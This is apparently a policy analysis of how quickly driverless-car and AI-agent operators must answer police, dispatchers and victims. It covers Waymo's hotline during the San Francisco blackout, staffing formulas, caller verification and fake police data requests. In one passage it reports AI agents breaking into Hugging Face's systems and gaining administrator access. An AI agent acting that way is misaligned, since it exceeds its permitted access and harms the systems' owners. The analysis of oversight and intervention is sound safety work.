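On 8 July, a week after California's duty took effect, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called a vehicle that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". Morrison did not name any companies or give the number of incidents, so the letter does not show how common the problem is or whether it is worse in some fleets than others.

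Morrison wanted better driving software. He did not ask in the letter for telephone lines, answer times or powers for remote staff. He called the failures a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare edge cases. California's regulations cover driving software too, by requiring companies to certify that it is designed to detect active emergency vehicles and respond to them.

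Better detection would help more than answering calls faster, because nobody has to call about a car that stays out of the way. But emergency crews will need a human to call as long as cars keep getting in their way.

NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those who did not address significant safety concerns. The accompanying announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency had started drafting its first major safety guidance for driverless car developers since 2017. On 31 July the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cited the July letter as a sign that scrutiny of the industry was accelerating along with innovation. The letter called for action but did not give police outside California a right to an answer within any set time.

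### People with no right to an answer

Companies have to respond within 30 seconds only when an official contacts them. Section 38751 gives no right to an answer to a pedestrian injured by a driverless car, a witness, another driver or the owner of a blocked driveway. Anyone can find the emergency number, because companies have to publish the plans that contain it, and a bystander may be able to use the voice device in the car.

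In a serious case, the bystander can call 911, and the dispatcher can then call the company. This is reasonable for an injury, since the caller needs an ambulance anyway, but it adds a person and a second wait between the witness and the car, and the 30 seconds start only when the dispatcher calls. The delay could matter if somebody is under the vehicle. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. A call would probably have been too slow to prevent that, but a witness would have had good reason to speak to the company directly to make sure the car stayed still afterwards.

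Calling 911 is much less suitable for a nuisance. In a letter quoted by the California State Assembly, San Francisco's transportation authority told regulators in January 2023 that driverless cars had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It suspected that reported cases were a fraction of the total, partly because many people would not think of calling 911 about a stalled car. A shop owner whose loading bay is blocked could call the police on a non-emergency number, but would then depend on an officer having time to call the company on the dedicated line.

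Some other groups have limited rights to information. Passengers in California must have a two-way link to remote staff in case the car develops a dangerous fault, but there is no time limit for staff to respond. Local authorities receive the name, telephone number and email address of a company contact before testing or deployment begins. After a collision, the company must have a way to provide the same owner or operator details that human drivers have to exchange. Another driver or a property owner can use these details to make an insurance claim, but not to get the car moved off the road.

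Members of the public can also complain to a regulator. A credible public report can lead the California DMV to demand information from a company. In Texas, anyone with a serious public safety concern can use the complaint process announced in TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But TxDMV warns that it is unlikely to act unless the vehicle's operation could cause death or serious bodily injury. A shop owner with a blocked loading bay would probably not meet that standard, and even a successful complaint would come too late for that day's deliveries.

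## How quickly someone must answer, and how many staff that takes

The deadline for answering should depend on the harm a delay would cause. An ambulance crew blocked by a driverless car cannot wait an hour for it to move, as a shop owner with a blocked loading bay could. Whether staff can meet the deadline depends on how many are on duty and how many calls arrive at once.

### Working back from the harm

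Let D be the time from a third party noticing a problem until the damage becomes serious or irreversible. Intervention time has to be shorter than D. Answering is only one of its five parts, so the time left for it is:

answer time < D − (trace + verify + decide + take effect)

Suppose a driverless car blocks an ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association has long estimated that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without CPR and defibrillation. The harm grows steadily, so whoever sets the deadline has to choose how much delay to accept. If they accept 90 seconds, the patient's chance of survival falls by 10 to 15 per cent. The dispatcher takes 15 seconds to find the company's number. The person who answers takes 10 seconds to find the car on a screen and 5 to decide what to do, and the car takes 30 to pull aside. That leaves 30 seconds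 to answer the call, which is also California's limit.

These figures are optimistic. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, said in Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* that a firefighter on a four-minute response will not look up which company and type of vehicle is in the way. If tracing takes a minute instead of 15 seconds, there is no time left for answering. There is also no time if the car's software prevents it from moving and a roadside crew has to drive out. In these cases even an immediate answer would be too late, so somebody at the scene has to be able to move the car.

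For a software agent, the Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of what a delay costs. At the average pace in the reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the agents' further actions would mount up like this:

| Time until someone answers | Further actions at 163 an hour |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 or 2 |
| 5 minutes | 14 |
| 1 hour | 163 |
| 24 hours | About 3,900 |

The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, though. Most of these actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates a command without executing it. The average also covers time the agents spent elsewhere. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were active inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half of the four and a half days.

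The agents needed almost 13 hours inside Hugging Face to gain administrator-level access. If that was when the damage became serious, an operator who took an hour to answer would still have left about 12 hours for the rest of the response. Cutting that hour to 30 seconds would have helped much less than shortening the trace, which took about a week.

Other agents can do irreversible damage much faster. An agent may need only one command to delete a company's only copy of a database or send money from the company's bank account. D is then close to zero, and no human can answer in time to stop it. A line answered within 30 seconds could still prevent further transfers. The right answer time for a software agent therefore depends on what the agent can do, which the operator usually knows before starting it.

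### Staffing an ordinary hour

Calls do not arrive evenly. A team that could comfortably handle 30 calls spread over an hour will keep some callers waiting when three ring in the same minute. Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, published a formula for this in 1917, and call centres still use it. It is known as Erlang C, and its symbols are:

- λ, the average number of calls that arrive per hour
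- h, the average time a member of staff spends on a call, in hours
- a = λ × h, the load, which is the average number of staff busy at any moment
- c, the number of staff on duty, which must be larger than a
- t, the time limit for answering, in hours
- C, the probability that a caller has to wait at all

The formula compares the situations in which everyone is busy with all possible situations:

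C = X ÷ (S + X)

X = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + a^(c−1) ÷ (c−1)!

Here c! means c × (c−1) × … × 1. The share of callers who get an answer within the limit is then:

1 − C × e^(−(c − a) × t ÷ h)

where e is about 2.718. The last factor is there because some of the callers who have to wait will still get through before the limit.

If 30 calls arrive each hour and each lasts four minutes, the load is 30 × 4/60 = 2, so two people are busy on average. With five on duty, X is 32/120 × 5/3 = 0.444, and S is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333 + 0.667 = 7. The chance that a caller has to wait is 0.444 ÷ 7.444, or 6 per cent. For a limit of 30 seconds, the last factor is e^(−0.375) = 0.687, so about 4 per cent of callers wait longer than that.

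| Staff on duty | Callers who wait at all | Answered within 30 seconds | Share of time each person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 61% | 67% |
| 4 | 17% | 86% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 96% | 40% |
| 6 | 2% | 99% | 33% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 99.7% | 29% |

Two people could handle all the calls if they came one after another, but answering quickly takes five or six people on duty, who spend most of their shift waiting. Keeping five on duty at all hours takes 840 staff hours a week, or 21 full-time staff working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training.

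If a small operator gets one four-minute call an hour, one person on duty would answer about 94 per cent of calls within 30 seconds, and two would answer 99.8 per cent. But keeping even one person on duty day and night takes more than four full-time jobs, which is more than a hobbyist with one agent could provide. Operators could reduce the number of staff they need by sharing a team. Ten companies with 30 calls an hour each would need 50 people on duty between them to answer 96 per cent of calls within 30 seconds separately, while a shared team would need 27. This saving depends on everyone in the team being able to see and stop every company's agents.

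### When one fault produces hundreds of calls

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up while waiting. A single fault across a fleet breaks the first assumption, because it gives hundreds of people a reason to call in the same hour.

Suppose such a fault raises calls from 30 an hour to 300. Six staff, each handling 15 calls an hour, can finish 90, so the queue grows by 210 an hour. After one hour, the newest caller has 210 others ahead and will wait 210 ÷ 90 hours, or 2 hours 20 minutes. If calls then drop back to 30 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 60 an hour and takes another three and a half hours to clear. A team that answered 99 per cent of calls on time in the morning could answer almost none on time from the afternoon until late evening.

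Calls may also take longer in a mass failure. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others during San Francisco's blackout, so staff might have to free one car before they could move the next. If each call takes eight minutes instead of four, six staff can clear only 45 calls an hour.

An operator could keep 27 people on duty at all times, enough to answer 96 per cent of 300 calls an hour within 30 seconds, but nearly all of these staff would be idle nearly all the time. Sorting the calls by urgency costs less. Suppose 30 of the 300 calls come from ambulances, fire crews and police, and the six staff always take these first. Urgent callers then wait one minute on average instead of more than two hours, but only about 39 per cent get through within 30 seconds, because all six staff are already on other calls. If the operator instead keeps five of the six free for urgent calls,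 96 per cent of urgent callers get an answer within 30 seconds, but the sixth person must handle all the other 270 calls.

The operator can do better still by removing the reason for the calls. If hundreds of cars have stopped over the same question, one person may be able to answer it for all of them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began to stop in the road.

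According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, the city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. They spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The longest call, which most people quoted afterwards, lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The city has not published the hold time for each call, but a typical wait was probably a few minutes, which is still several times longer than California law now allows.

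The dispatchers had little time to spare because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40 per cent more than usual, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

The filing gives detailed times for two emergencies. In one, the city sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and it met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. Somebody at Waymo had evidently taken the first request, and the crew was waiting mainly for someone to come and move the car, so a faster answer would have saved only part of the delay.

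The hold time mattered more at a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 asking companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. By comparison, the first unit had reached the fire within four minutes.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. It reported that at about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

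Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to continue without help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some reports were wrong that more than 1,500 cars were stranded. Waymo said the total also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the car in the rest.

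The two accounts differ somewhat. Waymo dates the surge to 5 p.m., but dispatchers had been calling since about 3 p.m., and firefighters had to move a Waymo near the burning substation soon after 2:20. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents and believed there were more, because crews don't stop to report stalled cars during an emergency.

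The hotline is also puzzling, because 31 calls in five hours is only about six an hour. By the Erlang formula, if calls averaged four minutes, three people reserved for dispatchers would have answered about 99 per cent of them within 30 seconds. At ten minutes a call, four people would have answered about 98 per cent that quickly. Calls in a blackout come in bunches, so the real need was somewhat higher, and police and firefighters on the street may have been calling the same number. But some of the 31 were repeat calls by people who had not got what they needed.

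Dispatchers' calls alone are very unlikely to have overwhelmed a company with 3,000 cars. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo said at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. This suggests that the two kinds of work depended on some of the same people or tools. If so, Waymo could have protected the hotline by assigning a few people only to it.

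The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, reached Waymo faster by contacting its executives directly. He got through "pretty immediately", the head of the city's emergency department told the hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes his texts and a phone call with the company's chief executive. Someone with the right number could clearly reach Waymo that evening, but a dispatcher with a blocked fire engine did not have that number.

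Dispatchers had run into the same problem on 8 June 2025, when there was no citywide blackout. They called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told regulators that it now gets an internal alert when cars suddenly send more requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said that cars with this instruction "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). So one decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

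These are sensible changes, and the first two address the cause of the backlog. It is harder to judge whether the hotline could now handle a surge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, could not tell the hearing how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. He also could not commit to feeding the city's messages about areas to avoid directly into Waymo's software, which might have kept the car away from the Grant Avenue fire. Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent on 20 December, so outsiders cannot calculate how many assistants it needed that evening.

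The next mass failure may have a cause that an instruction about dark traffic lights would not address. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several Waymos stuck in heavy traffic ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly either. The city recorded 42 incidents on the day of the blackout, and the largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Most of the 42 reached the city through 311, its non-emergency number, so city staff were also answering people who had nobody at Waymo to call.

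### Complaints from police and fire officials

WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* is based on a recording of a private meeting in March 2026, in which police, fire and emergency officials described their experience to NHTSA. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency department, said she saw "backsliding" on problems that had improved. Patrick Rabbitt of the city's fire department said Waymos were now frequently blocking fire stations, and that "their default is to freeze." William White, an Austin police lieutenant, said the cars often failed to respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told them.

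Nicole Jones of the San Francisco police said officers disliked having to put their heads inside a robotaxi to talk to its remote staff, and wanted microphones on the outside. In April, Austin officials told their city council that reaching a remote agent had sometimes taken up to three minutes. California's limit is 30 seconds, while Texas sets none. Austin officials had got through quickly in March, when a Waymo spent two minutes blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

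These officials' complaints are good evidence that long waits happen, but they don't show how common long waits are. The officials were describing cases that went wrong, and nobody has published the number of calls that went well. Waymo said that it valued their feedback and had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders in person. A spokesperson for Carroll's department told WIRED that the department had held productive talks with Waymo since the blackout about improving communication and agreeing on how to escalate problems.

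Calls from the company to emergency dispatchers also create work. Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics. If the company's remote assistant cannot tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3 per cent of these passengers needed to go to hospital. An assistant who could see more, or wake the passenger, would save the city an ambulance trip, so what the assistant can see and do matters as well as how quickly they respond.

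Timed test calls would show more about response times than complaints do. The closest published research is *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Texas transport department, but the researchers did not time any calls. Participants at a meeting they held in April 2024 said that waits for remote operators could be lengthy. The researchers also tried to compile a list of contacts for police and firefighters, which remained incomplete because several companies neither published their details nor replied. Texas did not require them to reply, and a company that ignores a researcher may still answer the police. Even so, an officer would need a number within seconds, far less time than the months the researchers had.

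### What counts as an answer

An operator can meet almost any deadline if a recorded greeting counts as an answer. Older emergency services have had to decide what counts, and three American examples are helpful.

The first concerns dangerous goods. The federal regulation 49 CFR 172.604 requires anyone who ships most kinds of hazardous material to put an emergency telephone number on the shipping papers. Someone must monitor that number while the material is in transport, including storage on the way. The person who answers must know the material and how to deal with an accident, or have immediate access to somebody who does. An answering machine or a call-back service does not satisfy the rule. Shippers can use an outside organisation if it accepts responsibility for giving the information and already has the details of the shipment. Many use CHEMTREC, a 24-hour centre that the chemical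 industry founded in 1971.

This is close to what a driverless fleet or a software agent needs. The duty lasts as long as the risk does, and a contact without relevant knowledge is not enough. It also shows how small operators could share a line. But the hazardous materials expert only gives advice, while the contact for an agent must be able to stop it. "Immediate access" to a colleague is also a loose standard when a fire engine is waiting, unless the response time is measured until the colleague speaks.

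Federal rules in 49 CFR Part 234 require a sign at each public railway level crossing with a toll-free number, a short explanation of the number's purpose and the crossing's inventory number. Anyone can call, such as a driver whose car has stalled on the tracks. The railway must be able to receive the report directly and promptly, and must then promptly warn trains authorised to run through the crossing. A loaded freight train can need a mile to stop, so a report delayed for five minutes at the wrong office may be useless.

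With the inventory number on the sign, the railway can trace a caller's exact location almost instantly. Ordinary people can also use the sign, whereas California's line for driverless cars is for officials. The rule uses the word "promptly" instead of setting a limit in seconds, so a slow answer is harder to prove.

The National Emergency Number Association, the professional body for 911 services, recommends that emergency call centres answer 90 per cent of calls within 15 seconds and 95 per cent within 20. In the example above, five staff would just meet both targets and four would miss both.

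| Service | Who can call | Who must answer | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous materials | Anyone with the shipping papers | An expert, or someone with immediate access to one | No call-backs; no limit in seconds |
| Railway crossings | Anyone who reads the sign | The railway or its answering service | Promptly |
| 911 | Anyone | A trained call-taker | 90% in 15 seconds, 95% in 20 |

A workable definition for agents can borrow from all three. A call is answered when the caller reaches a human who can find the agent and stop it or change its course, or who has already brought in a colleague who can. Time spent on transfers or waiting for a callback counts toward the response time. If a dispatcher reaches a receptionist after 20 seconds and a remote assistant four minutes later, the response time is four minutes and 20 seconds.

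### A maximum, a percentile or a test of mass failure

California's 30-second limit applies to every call. The rule is easy to understand, and an officer who has waited a minute knows that the company has broken it. But no company can meet the limit every time when calls arrive at random. A line that takes 30 calls an hour receives about 263,000 a year. Six staff would answer nearly 2,900 of them late, and eight would answer about 140 late. A regulator has to decide which of these breaches to pursue, and companies cannot know in advance which ones it will choose.

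A percentile standard, such as answering 95 per cent of calls within 30 seconds, allows for some late answers. Standards for 911 usually take this form, and a regulator can check compliance with test calls. If a company answers no more than 95 per cent of its calls in time, the chance that it will answer all of 59 randomly timed test calls in time is less than 5 per cent.

A yearly percentile target can hide a serious failure because late calls are rarely spread evenly over the year. Suppose a hotline takes 10,000 calls in a year and answers all of them on time except the 31 that San Francisco's dispatchers made during the blackout. It would still score 99.7 per cent. A 95 per cent target would let the company answer 500 calls late, and all of them could fall on the night the city most needed the hotline. Measuring each hour and each city separately would expose this, although a single late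 call in a quiet hour would then produce a very low score. A regulator could reasonably ignore hours with only a handful of calls unless one of the waits was very long.

Neither measure shows in advance what a company can do when half its fleet stops. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to let cities test them in exercises. Fleet size matters because ten times as many calls need only about five times as many staff on an ordinary day, as the shared team of 27 shows. But when one fault stops every car, a fleet ten times larger can generate ten times as many calls for a team only five times larger, which makes mass failures harder for large companies to handle.

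A regulator could run a simple test. It would name a scenario, such as a third of the cars in one city stopping at 5 p.m., and place calls as a dispatcher would while the company's staff work through a simulated queue. The regulator would check whether emergency callers still reach someone who can act within a minute or two, and how long the company takes to bring in more people. The test would also show whether the same staff handle both the hotline and the cars, which seems to have been the problem in San Francisco.

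In a mass failure, much of the load on a driverless car company comes from its own cars, and the company decides how many are on the road. Companies can fairly object that no telephone service performs normally in a disaster and that 911 centres get busy signals and queues too, but 911 centres do not cause the emergencies that people report to them. By Waymo's account, it kept its service open for almost an hour after requests began to pile up, partly so that passengers could finish their trips. A rule could require a company to stop sending out empty cars and taking new bookings as soon as emergency callers wait longer than the limit. The limit would have to be low enough to trigger this while the queue is still short, because cars already on the street would take time to clear.

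For most purposes, a percentile of response times, measured over short periods, is the better everyday standard, with a maximum as a backstop for the worst waits. The standard also needs a mass-failure test, because a fleet can score well for months and then be overwhelmed in one evening. For software agents, the test might involve several hundred copies of one agent misbehaving on many companies' systems at once. Each company would call about a different copy, and the operator's staff would have to recognise quickly that a single order could stop every copy.

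## Which callers to trust, and what each may demand

A person who answers within 30 seconds still has to decide whether to believe the caller. A power that lets a fire crew clear its exit would also let a robber stop a car with a passenger inside, and a competitor could report a shop's sales agent just to halt it. Operators therefore have to check callers, but every check adds to intervention time. In the earlier example of a blocked ambulance, only 30 of the 90 seconds were left for answering, so a one-minute identity check would have taken too long.

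### Fake requests from real police accounts

Technology companies already face this problem with requests for customers' data. US police normally need a warrant or subpoena, but they can instead send an emergency data request, stating that somebody will be hurt or killed unless the company hands over the data quickly. No court reviews it first. According to Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about computer crime, refusing a genuine request could lead to a death, while granting a false one gives a customer's details to a criminal.

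Criminals send fake emergency data requests from stolen police email accounts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a warning to companies, noted an increase in forum posts on the subject as of August 2024. One seller claimed to own government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Another criminal posted photos of a forged request to PayPal about a supposed child trafficking investigation. The request included a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it. Verizon gave a person's phone data to a stalker who had posed as a police officer, according to the news site 404 Media.

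The best figures come from Kodex, a company that screens police requests for about 60 companies. It told Krebs on Security that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in a year and that 485 of them, or 30 per cent, had failed a second check. Some of the failed requests may have been genuine but had faulty paperwork. Kodex also suspended nearly 4,000 police users that year, 460 of them in the United States.

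Buying a false identity is cheap. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that a teenager advertised fake requests in 2021 for $100 to $250 each. By 2024, another seller was charging $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Cyber Intel Brief*, found US police email accounts on sale for $1,000 and access to Kodex for $2,000. The sellers and products differ, so these prices don't show whether better checks have made fraud more expensive. But $2,000 would be a small expense for someone who wanted to stop a rival's fleet of 3,000 cars.

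### Four ways to check a caller

An operator can end the call and ring the caller's agency on a number the agency registered earlier. This defeats a caller who has faked the number on the operator's screen, because the second call goes to the real agency. The callback takes a minute or more if the agency has to find the officer. It also works badly in a disaster. During San Francisco's blackout, a company that called the city's 911 centre back on a public number would have had to compete with thousands of emergency calls, so agencies would need to register a separate number for callbacks.

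The FBI recommends contacting both the sender of a suspicious request and the authority that supposedly issued it. Contacting the authority is essential because, if the sender's mailbox has been stolen, the thief will receive any reply.

Agencies can also enrol before anything goes wrong. When a dispatcher calls, they give a code, which the operator checks against a list in about ten seconds. California's geofencing messages already require some such preparation. But criminals can steal an enrolled account or open a false one. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reports that hackers got into accounts on Kodex. Google confirmed in September 2025 that somebody had created a fake account in its portal for police requests, according to ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Group Breaches Google Law Enforcement Request System* (2025). Google disabled the account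 before anyone used it to request data.

A signed message carries a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The operator's computer can check the code in well under a second. Signing suits platforms and dispatch centres, which send messages from computers anyway, but is little use to an officer on foot with an ordinary telephone. Anyone who steals the key can also sign messages until the agency notices and cancels it.

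A voice device fixed to the vehicle gives partial proof that a caller can be trusted, because the caller must be standing beside the car, where the remote assistant can usually see them. Anyone can already stop a driverless car by standing in front of it, so an attacker gains almost nothing by requesting a pause through the device. The attacker must also be there in person and can reach only one car at a time, whereas someone with a stolen dispatcher's code could try to stop a whole fleet from another country.

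The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time it adds | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back a registered number | 1–3 minutes | The agency knows about the request | Busy lines |
| Enrolled agency's code | 10 seconds | The caller has the code | Stolen accounts |
| Signed message | Under 1 second | The sender has the secret key | Stolen keys |
| Device on the vehicle | Almost none | The caller is at the vehicle | Anyone can stand there |

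A victim who reports an attack by a software agent can show that they control the targeted system. The operator sends them a random string of characters to publish on the affected website, which takes a minute or two and requires no advance registration. A convincing voice proves very little, because AI agents can also make phone calls. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, a journalist describes using one to phone call centres and warns that people could use large numbers of them to waste staff time.

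In many cases the operator can check the caller's claim before establishing who the caller is. If the operator can see a fire engine waiting behind a stalled car, it hardly matters whether the caller is a firefighter or a neighbour.

### Less proof for what the operator can undo

The amount of proof should depend on what the caller wants. Let p be the chance that a request is genuine, B the harm that acting on it prevents if it is genuine, and C the harm that acting on it causes if it is false. Acting is better than refusing when:

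p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If C is small compared with B, even a doubtful request is worth granting. A short pause usually fits this description, because the operator can restart the agent. Moving a vehicle is harder to undo. The car can drive back, but that won't repair a fire hose it has run over or heal a person it has injured. Disclosing who runs an agent cannot be undone, because a stalker who learns the operator's address will still have it after the mistake is discovered.

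A quick pause reduces B for disclosure and removes most of the excuse for skipping the checks. Somebody facing a malfunctioning agent mainly needs it to stop, and once it has stopped, the name can usually wait for a court. Emergency data requests are different because police may need the data itself to save a life, as when they are looking for a kidnapped child. The formula may then favour disclosure even when there is a fair chance of fraud. Verizon provided records for about 90 per cent of such requests in the second half of 2023.

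| Request | Can the operator undo it? | Proof to require |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs and preserve them | Nothing to undo | A specific detail, such as a time or account name |
| Pause one agent for 15 minutes | Yes, by restarting it | A detail that matches the logs, or presence at the vehicle |
| Move a vehicle | Partly | Live pictures that fit the request, or an enrolled agency's code |
| Pause a whole fleet | Yes, but at high cost | An enrolled agency's confirmed request, or signs in the operator's own records of a shared fault |
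| Disclose who runs an agent | No | A legal order, confirmed with the authority that issued it |

The last row applies equally to a registry, platform or hosting company that holds the name.

Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, told Krebs on Security about a fraud that exploits easy pauses. An impersonator first asks a company to freeze an account, which seems harmless because it seeks no information. Days or weeks later the same person, now a familiar contact, asks the company to hand over the money. An operator can guard against this by checking each request according to what it asks for, so a caller who has obtained ten pauses still needs a legal order to get a name. Only pauses that turned out to be justified should count in a caller's favour.

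Pausing an agent is also not always safe. A car on a motorway should not stop in its lane, a drone has to land before its battery runs out, and an agent paused halfway through moving a company's payroll could leave some employees unpaid. Some agents protect other systems, and an attacker might ask for a pause to get past them. Before starting an agent, the operator should work out how it can pause safely, and require more proof from callers who ask to pause an agent that can't.

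### A police officer

A driverless car with a passenger inside has stopped in a narrow street and is blocking an ambulance. A police officer uses the voice device to ask the assistant to move the car 20 metres forward. The assistant keeps the car still while it checks the cameras. After about ten seconds, it has seen the ambulance, a police car and a clear stretch of road, and it directs the car forward without needing to confirm the officer's name.

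Suppose the person in uniform instead asks for the car to turn into an empty alley. The assistant can no longer tell from the pictures why the request was made, and a uniform is easy to buy. The assistant should ask for a code or for confirmation from the dispatch centre, since a mistake could put the passenger in danger. California requires an assistant to obey an officer during a traffic stop, so operators there need a check that takes seconds. If the officer later wants the passenger's name for an investigation, the assistant should pass the request to the company's legal staff, who can call the police department back.

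### A platform

Suppose a code-sharing site finds an account uploading malicious files, and the account has an agent identifier that the site can trace to an operator. The site sends the operator a signed message containing the identifier and the times of three uploads. The operator's computer verifies the signature almost instantly, and an employee on duty finds the uploads in the log and pauses the agent. Over the next few minutes, the employee reads what else the agent has done and decides whether to keep it stopped. The site could have closed the account itself, but the agent might then have continued elsewhere.

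The signature proves that the message came from the site, but the site could be wrong, or could be reporting a competitor's agents to get rid of them, so the operator should check its own records for the uploads. The site does not need the name of the customer who deployed the agent, and the operator should not disclose it without a legal order.

### A victim, and someone pretending to be one

Suppose the manager of the small hotel in the earlier example has reached the travel agency whose agent made the false bookings. The manager has no code or signing key, but can read out booking numbers. An agency employee finds the numbers in the log within two minutes, pauses the agent for 15 minutes, and meanwhile calls the hotel on its published number. If the manager confirms the complaint, the agent stays paused.

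Now suppose the caller is a rival who made a real booking through the agent to get a booking number to quote. The hotel's real manager denies having complained, and the agency restarts the agent. The agent normally handles 60 bookings an hour and earns $4 on each. The pause interrupts 15 customers, and a third of them go elsewhere, which costs the agency $20. Ten minutes of an employee's time costs another $5, bringing the total cost of the hoax to $25.

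If the complaint had been genuine, the agent might have made ten more false bookings in those 15 minutes, each costing the hotel $80 for a room it could not sell. That makes B $800. With C at $25, the agency should pause whenever the chance that the caller is genuine exceeds 25 ÷ 825, or about 3 per cent. A caller who gives a matching booking number is surely more likely than that to be genuine.

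The answer changes if the caller asks the agency to stop all 1,000 of its agents. A false request would then cost about $20,000. If only one agent is malfunctioning, stopping the other 999 prevents no harm, so the chance that the caller is right would have to exceed 96 per cent to justify the stop. Hoaxes that caused a pause every quarter of an hour for eight hours would cost $800, so the agency should not grant a second pause on the same booking number without new evidence.

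These calculations count the hotel's losses and the agency's losses equally, but the agency bears the loss from a false pause and the hotel bears the loss from a refused one. If the choice were theirs, many operators would probably ask for more proof than 3 per cent implies. That is a good reason to include the short pause in any legal duty to provide a contact.

### How European law divides callers

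European Union law already sets different contact rules for different callers. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other internet intermediaries, requires each company to have an electronic contact point for public authorities and a separate one for users, which must not rely solely on automated tools. Hosting companies must also let anyone report illegal content, including people who don't use the service.

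The Act also lets national regulators appoint trusted flaggers, organisations expert in finding particular kinds of illegal content. Platforms must give their reports priority and decide on them without undue delay. The status gets a report read sooner, but the platform still decides whether to remove the content. A flagger that sends too many inaccurate reports can lose the status. Operators of agents could treat large platforms and national cybersecurity teams in much the same way. The hotel manager, who may complain once in ten years, has no track record and would still need the short pause.

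The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives authorities much more power. A hosting company must remove content or block access to it within one hour of receiving a removal order. According to the regulation's preamble, contact points at companies exposed to terrorist content should be reachable at any time. Each order must carry the authority's authentication, and an authority that has never sent the company an order must normally explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours beforehand. If an order contains obvious errors or too little information to act on, the hour starts only once the company receives clarification. The company must keep removed content for six months, which makes a wrong removal easier to reverse.

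An hour may be a short time for a company to read a legal order, but it is far too long for a blocked ambulance to wait. The advance notice is more useful for agents because it allows part of the verification to be done when nobody is waiting.

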